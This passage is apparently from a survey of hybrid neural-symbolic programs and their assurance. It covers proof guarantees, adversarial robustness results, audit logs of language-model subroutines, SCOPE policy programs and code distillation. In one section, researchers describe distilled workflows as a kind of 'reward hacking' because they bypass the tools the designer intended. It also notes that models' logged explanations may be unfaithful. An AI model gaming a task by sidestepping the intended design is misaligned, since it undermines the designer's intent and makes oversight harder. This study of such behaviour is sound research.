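Bembenek and Murray use addition to show how this affects proofs. From the rule `a + b = c`, we can prove that the sum of two digits is never smaller than either digit. If the program is symbol-correct, the proof applies to the handwritten digits. Otherwise, the result is guaranteed only for the digits the network outputs. If the network classifies a 9 and a 1 as a 2 and a 1, the program returns 3, which is smaller than the handwritten 9, even though the proof is valid.

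As in the self-driving example from Marconato and colleagues, a property proved about `pedestrian` holds for real pedestrians only to the extent that the network grounds that concept correctly. Quantifying the guarantee therefore requires measuring the network's detection rate as well as proving the property. If the code provably stops the car whenever `pedestrian` is true, and the network detects 99% of pedestrians, then the car stops for at least 99% of them.

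Proofs and concept labels are therefore more useful together than either is alone. The labels can be used to measure how often the network is right about the world, and the proof establishes what that rate implies for the output of the explicit code.

### When attackers change the input

Verification can underestimate a program's robustness because it may fail to certify safe inputs, while attacks can overestimate it because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one failed. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) uses attacks to compare ordinary networks with hybrid programs written in Scallop. Like DeepProbLog, Scallop is a language that trains networks through logical rules. To save time, it keeps only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer.

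In each comparison, both systems started with the same kind of network. The hybrid passed that network's outputs to a program, while the ordinary network used learned layers all the way from input to answer. The attacker knew the network's weights and the program's rules, and could change each input value slightly.

The following table gives the percentage of correct answers before and during the attacks, with k set to 3. The figures during attacks are calculated from the share of accuracy lost, as reported by Richards and colleagues.

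| Task | Network, normal | Network, attacked | Hybrid, normal | Hybrid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 | 90.5 | 98.6 | 94.2 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 | 0.3 | 96.3 | 86.3 |
| Count the 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5 | 66.9 | 98.1 | 89.3 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 | 2.2 | 71.3 | 4.1 |
| Leaf species | 86.3 | 34.5 | 81.8 | 24.1 |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6 | 20.8 | 73.4 | 0.7 |
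| Spoken words | 86.2 | 29.0 | 84.8 | 11.1 |

The hybrids were more robust on the digit tasks. The counting task is the best evidence, because the hybrid and the ordinary network were about equally accurate before the attack. The sum of five digits is weaker evidence, because the ordinary network had barely learned that task.

On CIFAR-10, the attacks defeated both systems almost completely. On the last three tasks, the hybrid was less robust than the ordinary network. The leaf and speech programs used concepts that people can recognise, such as the shape of a leaf or the sounds in a word, but this didn't make the networks that detected those concepts any harder to fool.

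The difference is likely because the digit programs contain exact arithmetic, which an attacker can't disturb. To change the answer, the attacker has to make the network misread a digit, and digit networks are fairly robust. An ordinary network has to learn the arithmetic as well, which gives the attacker more to exploit. In the other tasks, the rules mostly look up the answer from the concepts, so they offer little protection if the concepts are easy to change.

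Results with accidental damage such as blur and noise were less one-sided. The hybrids lost less accuracy on digits. On damaged leaf images, Richards and colleagues reported 61.6% accuracy for their best hybrid and 60.2% for the ordinary network, a difference too small to favour either.

The Pathfinder task is to decide whether a path connects two dots. The hybrid's network outputs the probability of a dot at each of 1,024 positions and of a link at each of 1,984 others, and the program checks whether the links join the dots. Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs over the images and found that the predicted dots and links didn't match the real ones. The network produced much the same pattern of dots and links for every image and determined the answer by switching a single dot on or off.

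They could see this shortcut because the program exposes its intermediate outputs. The ordinary network has no comparable outputs to plot. They suggest the shortcut also made the hybrid easy to attack, since changing one dot was enough to reverse the answer. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single task, and the leaf and speech programs were also easier to attack than ordinary networks.

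### Logs of what a language model did

None of these guarantees is easy to apply to a large language model that reads free text. An alternative is to record every call so that people can check it afterwards. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python framework for this. A programmer declares a subroutine by giving its input and output types and a short description, and a language model carries it out. Ordinary code decides which subroutine runs next.

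The framework stores each prompt, input and output in a database and records which outputs went into which later calls. An auditor can start from a sentence in the final report and trace it back to the original text. Experts can also rate individual outputs. A second subroutine learns to imitate their ratings, and the framework then prefers prompts that score well. The same subroutine may therefore run under different prompts at different times, so an auditor needs the stored prompt as well as the subroutine's name.

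Raab and colleagues used the framework to process public comments on projects that need an environmental review under US law. Their program, CommentNEPA, summarises each letter, extracts the writer's concerns with supporting quotes, assigns the concerns to categories, and summarises each category. They compared its output with the work of experts on 1,616 letters:

| Project | Letters | Quote precision | Quote recall | Category precision | Category recall |
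|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory | 49 | 90.7% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Nuclear power plant | 82 | 58.0% | 30.1% | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 80.8% | 17.9% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Solar energy plan | 1,198 | 72.7% | 23.5% | 35.7% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 73.7% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 49.9% |

As in the tests of neural modules, precision is the share of the program's choices that match the experts', and recall is the share of the experts' choices that the program found. The researchers compared quotes sentence by sentence and categories letter by letter.

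The low quote recall is partly a difference in style, since some experts select long passages. In one letter excerpt, an expert selected all of the text, while the program selected only four quotes. Recall also fell as letters became longer, which could mean that the model misses material in long texts. Style is a less convincing explanation for why the program missed half of the categories that the experts found. Raab and colleagues consider this result reasonable given up to 62 categories, many of them easy to confuse, but they acknowledge that critical information may be getting lost.

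Some of these errors are much easier to find from the log than others. Ordinary code checks that each quote appears in the letter, allowing for small differences, so the model can't invent one. If the model assigns a concern to the wrong category, an auditor can find the mistake by reading the log. But if the model overlooks a concern, the log won't show it, and the auditor would have to read the whole letter to notice. Omissions may also be the more serious mistake, since the process is meant to ensure that officials consider what the public wrote.

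The log can also contain the model's explanations for its outputs, but these explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful. The evaluation used no expert feedback, so it doesn't test whether auditing improves the program.

### Policies broken into narrow questions

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) makes each neural call much easier to check. It turns a written policy, such as a rule for when a support agent must pass a customer to a colleague, into a program with three kinds of parts. Predicates are questions that a small language model answers from a fixed list, usually yes or no. Extractors are ordinary functions that select or count parts of the text. Python code then determines which text each question applies to and combines the answers into a verdict.

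One of their programs checks whether an automated critic has judged a short fitness message correctly. Five predicates test whether the message breaks particular guidelines, and two functions count its words and sentences. Two more predicates examine the critic's evidence. For every call to the model, the program logs the exact input text and the model's answer. An auditor can answer the same question from the same text and compare the two answers.

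The small model receives only the question and the selected text, and it returns only the answer, without reasoning. A yes-or-no answer can pass just one bit to the code, which limits leakage. How the model gets that answer from the text is still as hidden as before.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program. It starts with the whole policy as one question and looks for examples that the program gets wrong. It then rewords questions, splits them or moves work into code. Other instances of the model generate cases where the program and the policy are likely to disagree. Removing these cases lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points on three of the four tasks.

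Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on tasks that they assembled themselves. Besides the fitness task, these ask whether a support agent was right to escalate a complaint, whether a research plan is valid, and which parts of a financial dashboard a user is referring to. The first two columns of scores use GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model they ran during the search:

| Task | Nano, one prompt | Nano, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5 with reasoning, one prompt |
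|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness messages | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Escalation | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Research plans | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Dashboard | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The programs brought a weak model fairly close to a much stronger one. Part of the gain comes from adapting to the task, since the single prompts in the table were not tuned to it. When the researchers optimised a single prompt for nano, its best scores were between 0.61 and 0.69 on the first three tasks and 0.56 on the dashboard task, still well below SCOPE's. AFlow, a rival method that also writes programs, scored 0.86 on escalation, but SCOPE did better on the other three tasks.

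SCOPE's verdicts were also more stable. On the dashboard task, two open models running SCOPE programs changed their answer at least once in five runs on 5–7% of examples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the open models ran without reasoning and the other two ran with it, so the narrow questions may not explain the whole difference.

Weaker models ended up with more predicates, because the search keeps splitting questions that the model can't answer reliably. Under the error budget, splitting lowers the limit on failures only if the narrow questions' error rates add up to less than the broad question's. For example, suppose a model gets a broad question wrong 15% of the time. Splitting it into five narrow ones lowers the limit to 10% if the model gets each wrong 2% of the time, but raises it to 20% if it gets each wrong 4% of the time. The true failure rate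 could be well below these limits, because all the calls in a run go to the same model and its errors may occur together.

The budget also gives a minimum error rate for the worst predicate. A program with seven predicates and an accuracy of 0.85 is wrong on 15% of inputs, so if its code is right, at least one predicate must be wrong on more than 2% of all inputs. An auditor can find out which one by checking a sample of logged calls.

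Such a check is worth doing because only the final verdicts are labeled during the search. When a verdict is wrong, the stronger model infers which answer was probably at fault. Two wrong answers that cancel out would go unnoticed because the verdict would still be correct. Each revision has to follow from a clause in the policy, which should help keep the questions close to their intended meaning. But the labels for the invented cases come from Claude's reading of the policy. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on that reading and that formally verifying such programs is an open problem.

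With a strong enough model, there may be less reason to split questions, or none. When Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions for the fitness task, the search ended with a program whose single predicate contained the whole policy. Accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93, and the log for each verdict shrank to one question and one answer.

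## Trials that move work from neural parts into explicit code

SCOPE's search sometimes moved a task from the small language model to ordinary code. Code distillation does this deliberately, replacing a neural call with a function written to reproduce the call's recorded outputs from its recorded inputs. When this succeeds, that step no longer contains a neural network to bound or audit.

### Replacing one call

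Kumar and colleagues, who compared Python workflows with the language model they call, also tried to turn some of their pseudo-tools into code. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the workflow on training examples and record every input and output of one pseudo-tool. One option is to keep only the records from runs that ended in a correct answer.
2. Give a strong coding model the pseudo-tool's description and the recorded pairs, and ask for several candidate functions.
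3. Run every candidate on all the recorded inputs and pick the one that reproduces the most outputs.
4. Show the coding model the cases that this function got wrong and ask for new candidates, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Test the best function on held-out cases, and keep it only if it rarely returns a wrong answer.

A function may also decline to answer, in which case the workflow calls the language model as before. Suppose a pseudo-tool has to find a patient's weight in a doctor's note, and the coding model proposes this:

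```
def weight_kg(note):
    found = re.findall(r"(\d+) kg", note)
    return int(found[0]) if len(found) == 1 else None
```

The function looks for a whole number followed by "kg". For "weighs 70 kg" it returns 70. For "weighs eleven stone" it finds nothing and returns `None`, so the language model reads the note instead. For "has lost 5 kg since May" it returns 5, and the workflow continues with the wrong weight. The fifth step is meant to limit this last kind of mistake, because the workflow can't recover from it.

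If such a function returned no answer for a fifth of the notes, a fifth of the calls would still be opaque, and the log would record which ones.

The recorded outputs are the model's own answers, so the function also learns the model's mistakes. Keeping only the runs with correct final answers removes some of those mistakes, but not the ones that cancelled out or didn't affect the result. It also leaves a larger share of easy cases, so a function can do better on the records than it will in use.

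Kumar and colleagues applied the method to their workflows for 13 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding model, 12 pseudo-tools on seven of the tasks passed the checks and changed substantially. (The paper then refers to seven pseudo-tools, probably meaning the seven tasks.) If the 13 tasks are among the 19 in the main comparison, their workflows contain at least 34 pseudo-tools, so at most about a third became code. The researchers plot the effect on accuracy and cost without giving figures. The count shows how many steps can be partly written as code, but we can't tell how many model calls this removed because the paper doesn't report how often the new functions decline.

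### Replacing the whole workflow

The same method can rewrite an entire workflow. The coding model then writes the top-level function, which may call the existing pseudo-tools or ignore them. Kumar and colleagues tried this on eight tasks. Costs are in US dollars per 100 questions:

| Task | Hand-written, score | Hand-written, cost | Distilled, score | Distilled, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
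| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Meeting planning | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Tracking objects in a story | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Assigning people to teams | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Medical formulas | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Medical rules | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A cost of zero means the program never calls a language model, so on trip planning and the basketball rules, distillation removed every neural part and greatly improved the score. It did the same for meeting planning, with a score of 1.00, when it started from pseudo-tools designed by a language model. On the other six tasks in the table, the average score fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57, and the average cost rose from $0.35 to $0.57.

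The programs that needed no model extracted the facts from the question by matching text patterns, then searched for a solution. This works when the questions have regular wording. It is much harder with a murder mystery told in prose, and the researchers saw no such shortcuts on the three story tasks. They point out that many benchmark problems are hard for language models but not hard to compute.

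Kumar and colleagues describe these programs as a kind of "reward hacking" because they bypass the tools the designer meant them to use. Every step is now explicit, but some of the programs are hundreds of steps long, and readers lose the short list of named steps that made the workflow easy to follow.

Most of these programs also worked on new cases, which surprised the researchers. The basketball test set has only 46 questions, though, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Those questions also share the wording of the training set, so the score doesn't measure how the programs handle different phrasing.

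### Scripts without a fallback

*Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer safeguards when it replaces model calls with code. A programmer declares a function by its inputs, outputs and description, and a language model acts as the function whenever the program calls it. During training, the model also writes notes on its mistakes, and these notes stay in its prompt. An optional feature then has the model write a "substitution script" from the description and the remembered calls. The script must compile, but it does not have to pass a test on held-out cases. It then handles all later calls until further training changes the function.

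One task is to identify the species of an iris from measurements of the flower. GPT-4o wrote a script equivalent to this:

```
if petal_length < 2.5:    species = "Setosa"
elif petal_length < 5.0:  species = "Versicolor"
else:                     species = "Virginica"
```

The script was 92.72% accurate, compared with 98.18% for the language model, and about 17,000 times faster, averaging 0.0755 milliseconds per call instead of 1,284. It kept most of the model's accuracy while using a rule that anyone can read and dispute.

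The results on four other classification tasks were far less regular. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had no examples and when it could remember up to 40 earlier calls:

| Task | Model, no examples | Script, no examples | Model, 40 calls | Script, 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 78.8 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 73.3 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 37.2 | 89.7 | 73.0 | 10.1 |
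| Horse colic outcome | 54.5 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 46.5 |
| Insurance sales | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 80.3 |

GPT-4o wrote the first mushroom script, which calls a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul or fishy and edible otherwise. The script was right far more often than GPT-4o was when it judged each mushroom directly. GPT-4o treated an almond smell as a sign of poison, which was wrong for this dataset, and the script happens to ignore almond smells. The script uses a different theory from the one GPT-4o applied when judging directly, so reading it would not help explain why GPT-4o had been wrong.

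The later mushroom script scored 10.1% on a question with two possible answers, so reversing all its answers would give about 90%, almost the same as the first script. It probably used a similar rule with the labels swapped. Testing it on a few held-out cases or reading the script would have revealed this.

Scripts did worst at predicting numbers. For used car prices, the root mean square error rose from about 22,000 to 109,000. The printed script starts at 20,000, subtracts 1,000 for each year of age, makes deductions for mileage and accidents, and adds 2,000 for a clean title. It can't return more than 22,000 for any car built by 2023, whatever the model. It also doesn't use the names of the car and its engine, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of handling text in fixed code. An engineer can easily see these faults and what to add, as with the missing slope term in the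 original braking program, but seeing them doesn't improve the predictions.

### Making a correction as small as possible

An unrestricted network that corrects a formula can cancel the formula and take over the prediction, as the braking example showed. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with APHYNITY, a training method that fits the data with known physics plus a network while keeping the network's contribution as small as possible.

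The method applies to systems that change over time. X is the state of the system, dX/dt is its rate of change, F_p is the physical formula, which has unknown constants, and F_a is the network:

```
minimise    ‖F_a‖
subject to  dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X)   for every recorded trajectory
```

The size ‖F_a‖ is the square root of the sum of the network's squared outputs over the training data. The model never fits real data exactly, so training minimises ‖F_a‖ plus a weight times the error in the predicted trajectories. The weight rises as long as any error remains, so fitting the trajectories gradually becomes a requirement.

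A pendulum with friction makes a simple test case. Its state is its angle and angular speed, and the simulated pendulum obeys

```
angular acceleration = −ω² × sin(angle) − 0.2 × angular speed
```

The first term is gravity, with ω set so that a small swing takes six seconds, and the second is friction. Yin and colleagues supplied only the gravity term, with ω unknown, so the network had to learn the friction.

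Fitted by itself, the frictionless formula got the period wrong by 13.2%, because it distorted gravity to make up for the missing friction. With the network added, the error in the period fell to 4.0%, and the forecasts became nearly as good as those of the true equation. They were also much better than the forecasts of a network with no physics. For a chemical reaction in which substances spread and react, the forecasts with the network were still much less accurate than those of the true equation. But there, as with damped waves, adding the network greatly reduced the error in the physical constants:

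| System | Physics supplied | Error in constants, physics alone | Error in constants, with network | Squared size of the network term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no friction | 13.2% | 4.0% | 132 |
| Pendulum | complete | 0.45% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| Waves | no damping | 10.4% | 0.31% | 71 |
| Waves | complete | 1.38% | 0.70% | 4.54 |
| Reaction | spreading only | 67.6% | 2.3% | 67 |
| Reaction | complete | 0.17% | 0.096% | 0.0000015 |

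When the supplied physics was complete, training shrank the network term. For the pendulum, the term still had a squared size of 2.3 even with the exact equation, partly because the simulation and the training used different numerical methods.

### When there is only one answer

A measure of the network's share is useful only if the split between physics and network is unique. Yin and colleagues prove that a smallest network correction exists if, for any possible behaviour, the set of permitted formulas contains one that is closest to it. They also prove that the split is unique if there is always exactly one closest formula.

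The smallest correction may not determine the formula, or may not exist. If the permitted formulas predict either 10 or 20 metres and the truth is 15, both need a correction of 5, so the smallest correction fits two formulas. If a constant must be greater than 14 but the best value is 14, moving the constant closer to 14 keeps shrinking the correction, so there is no smallest one. Neither problem can occur if the set of formulas includes its boundary and every weighted average of any two of its members, as it does in all the experiments.

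A unique split still needn't be the true one, because the method finds the closest formula, which can absorb part of what is missing. Suppose that a car's brakes take a tenth of a second to engage, so that the true braking distance is

```
braking = speed**2 / 14 + 0.1 * speed
```

The supplied theory is `speed**2 / c` with c unknown, and the data cover speeds of 10 and 20 metres per second. The missing term adds 1 metre at the lower speed and 2 at the higher. But the network's correction is smallest when c is about 13.03, which leaves it only 0.47 metres to add at the lower speed and 0.12 to subtract at the higher. The network then appears to contribute very little, but the visible formula gives the wrong braking strength. Some of the remaining 4% error in the pendulum's period may have the same cause.

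### The size of the correction as a measure of opacity

The squared sizes in the table can't be compared across systems because they depend on the units and grow with the amount of data. Dividing them by the squared size of the whole prediction converts them to shares that can be. In the braking example, the formula's squared predictions add up to about 1,000.7 and the network's to 0.24, so the network supplies 0.02% of the total. This is the most direct measure of the opaque share for any kind of hybrid program, because it is calculated from the outputs and doesn't require a judgement about which part deserves credit.

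A component's share of the squared total can mislead when small effects accumulate. For small swings of the simulated pendulum, peak friction is about 19% of peak gravity, so friction makes up less than 4% of the squared total. Yet after five swings, friction has reduced the width of the swing to about a twentieth of what it was, while a forecast without friction would show no reduction. Anyone measuring how much a forecast depends on the network should therefore also run the program with the network switched off and compare the results at the time that matters.

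### Turning a network into a formula

Once a network's job is small and well defined, symbolic regression may find a formula to replace it. The method builds expressions from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, and scores each by its error and length. Many versions use evolutionary search, which keeps the best expressions and alters or combines them to make new ones. The result is often a list of the most accurate formula found at each length, from which a person can choose.

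Applied to the pendulum, the search would treat the trained correction as a source of data. Suppose the network returns these values:

| Angle | Angular speed | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| −0.3 | 2.0 | −0.40 |

The formula `−0.2 * angular_speed` reproduces all three without using the angle. Replacing the network with it would leave a program with no neural part, and a physicist would recognise the formula as friction.

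In 2020, Rackauckas and colleagues recovered explicit terms from networks inside universal differential equations, their name for equations in which a network stands in for unknown terms. In one example, a model of predators and prey, they supplied the terms for how each population changes by itself and let a network learn how the two affect each other. They then searched for a combination of a few simple terms that matched the network, and recovered the product of the two populations, the term in the original equations.

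In the same year, Cranmer and colleagues showed how a network's design can make the search easier. Their network predicted the motion of particles in two stages. The first computed a list of numbers for each pair of particles, and the second used the totals to predict each particle's acceleration. Training encouraged the lists to be short. The researchers could then look for a formula for each stage separately, which is far easier than finding one for the whole network, and they recovered known force laws. They also extracted a new formula for how dark matter gathers in simulations of the universe. The formula was more accurate than the network it came from on a kind of data held back from training.

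That last result is a good reason to try replacing the network with a formula even when nobody needs to read the formula. The result isn't guaranteed, because a formula can also reproduce the network's errors or fit only within the range of the data. For example, if the pendulum never moved faster than 0.3, then `−0.2 * speed` and `−0.2 * sin(speed)` would differ by less than 2% on every recorded case. At a speed of 3, the first gives −0.6 and the second about −0.03.

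The more recent systems in this section use a language model to propose Python or C# code instead of searching through formulas. They can express more kinds of theories, since code can contain conditions and loops. But they no longer produce a systematic list of the best formula at each length, so a reader doesn't know whether a shorter function would have worked as well.

### Code for the certain part and networks for the rest

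*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between code and learned probabilities before any training. Its system learns to predict what happens in simulated businesses. Code can handle the payment for a new oven because the price is always the same, but the number of customers varies by chance, so the system learns probabilities for it.

A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the code from a description of the business. Separate functions check whether an action is allowed, apply its effects, and make daily changes, such as paying salaries. When a prediction is wrong, the model proposes several edits, each adding, removing or replacing one function. The system keeps an edit only if it also improves predictions on other recorded cases. In a simulated theme park, this raised accuracy from 85.9% to 94.5% in predicting whether an action is allowed.

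The system builds a graph of the uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those it influences on the same day. The language model proposes the first graphs, and a search adjusts them to fit the data while keeping them plausible. In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, an effect missing from the description. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

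A reader can question an arrow in the graph, such as the one between coffee and milk, but the size and shape of each influence are harder to question because a neural network computes the probabilities for each quantity. The graph also restricts these networks less than it seems to. Each network receives the quantities with arrows into its own quantity, along with the action, the previous day's full state and all of the current day's deterministic values. Yesterday's cleanliness can therefore affect today's customers even where the graph has no arrow from cleanliness to customers.

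The division worked well for planning. In the theme park, an agent that planned with the full system avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs, compared with 29% when the system predicted the uncertain quantities independently of one another and 27% when a language model predicted the next state. The coffee shop results are just as striking, but they don't test the generated code, because the planner used the simulator's own rules for the deterministic effects. They also show that prediction error can be a poor guide to structure. All the versions predicted the coffee shop about equally well, but the full system finished with about twice as much money as the version without links and six to ten times as much as the versions with poorly chosen links.

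Code wasn't always more accurate than the language model at the part it was meant to handle. For deterministic numbers in the theme park, the language model's error was 0.084 on a normalised scale, and the generated code's was 0.176. One likely difficulty is the score for how exciting the rides are, which gives less and less credit for duplicate rides by a formula that the documentation leaves out. Another code-writing method using the same language model never found this formula. It is short and exact, so it is well suited to code, but the code's writer must first guess it. The code did better on categories, where it made no mistakes, and the whole system took about 11 seconds per prediction, against 222 for the language model.

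Lymperopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify in advance which quantities are deterministic. This is reasonable for payments and opening hours, but in a less familiar domain, which quantities are deterministic is part of the theory the system is supposed to find.

### Agreement on recorded cases

Code that matches a neural part on every recorded input may still behave differently on a new one. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) explain that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, and that no algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, so one can only limit how often they are likely to disagree.

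Their limit applies to a program f that matches its target on N inputs drawn at random. Before seeing those inputs, we give f a probability p. Then, with confidence 1 − δ:

```
error rate of f ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / N
```

In the Scientist AI proposal, every bit of length halves a program's probability. Under that rule, if a 100-bit function matches on 1,000 random inputs, the limit on its disagreement rate is about 7% at 95% confidence. For a function of 5,000 bits, or around 600 characters of plain text, the limit is 347%, which rules nothing out. It would take about 48,000 matching inputs to reach 7%. A language model would give ordinary code a higher probability, which would lower the limit, but agreement would still be better evidence for a short function than for a long one, because far more long functions could agree by luck.

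Testing on fresh held-out cases avoids this penalty. As with the error budget for neural calls, about 300 correct answers in a row put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, however long the function is. This holds for a single test, but if a coding model keeps revising a function until it passes on the same held-out cases, a pass becomes weaker evidence of a low error rate with each revision. Both kinds of limit also apply only to inputs like those in the sample.

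Choosing test inputs well can greatly reduce the number needed. Chan and Cotterell sample many programs from a language model, find the input on which the programs' disagreement is most informative, ask for the correct output, and discard the programs that got it wrong. They stop when one group of matching programs holds more than half of the remaining probability. If 16 equally likely groups remain and each answer rules out half of them, four questions are enough. For most of the language models they tried, their method beat the model working alone on CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden Python functions, by up to 22 percentage points.

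The same idea could improve code distillation, because the original neural part can still be queried. Suppose one script for irises separates two species at a petal length of 5.0 and another at 4.8, and no recorded flower lies between those lengths. Calling the language model with a length of 4.9 would distinguish the two scripts. This assumes the neural part gives the same answer every time, as Chan and Cotterell's method requires, but language models often don't.

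### Perception and very long functions

In all these successes, the code works on variables that were extracted beforehand. The iris script takes a petal length that a person measured, the force laws take the positions of particles, and CASSANDRA's code takes a list of named quantities in a simulator. Where the input was loose prose, as in the murder mysteries, distilled workflows still called the language model, and the car price script dropped the text.

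Nobody has found a short formula that reliably decides from the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit whether it is a 3, and there may not be one. People write a 3 in many ways, and a rule that covered them all might have to be nearly as long as the network. Perception might still become code, since a coding model could write image-processing routines that nobody has thought of. But none of these trials replaced a network that processes images, so the perception leaves of a hybrid program are likely to be the last parts that code replaces.

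A program can also be explicit without being readable. A trained network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, so one could print it as Python, with a line for each of a million weights. The resulting program would contain no neural call, but it would be no easier to understand than the network.

The generated workflows with hundreds of steps fall between this printout and the three-line iris script. A reader can follow one question through them, find the line that caused a mistake and change it, which is much more than a network allows. Predicting what such a program will do with a new question is harder, and Kumar and colleagues leave the auditing of learned workflows to future research. A useful first test would be to ask for the best function of 10 lines, then 50, then 200, and measure how much accuracy improves with length. If 10 lines do nearly as well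 as 200, the short version is the better theory to read, and the long one can be kept for cases where the two disagree.
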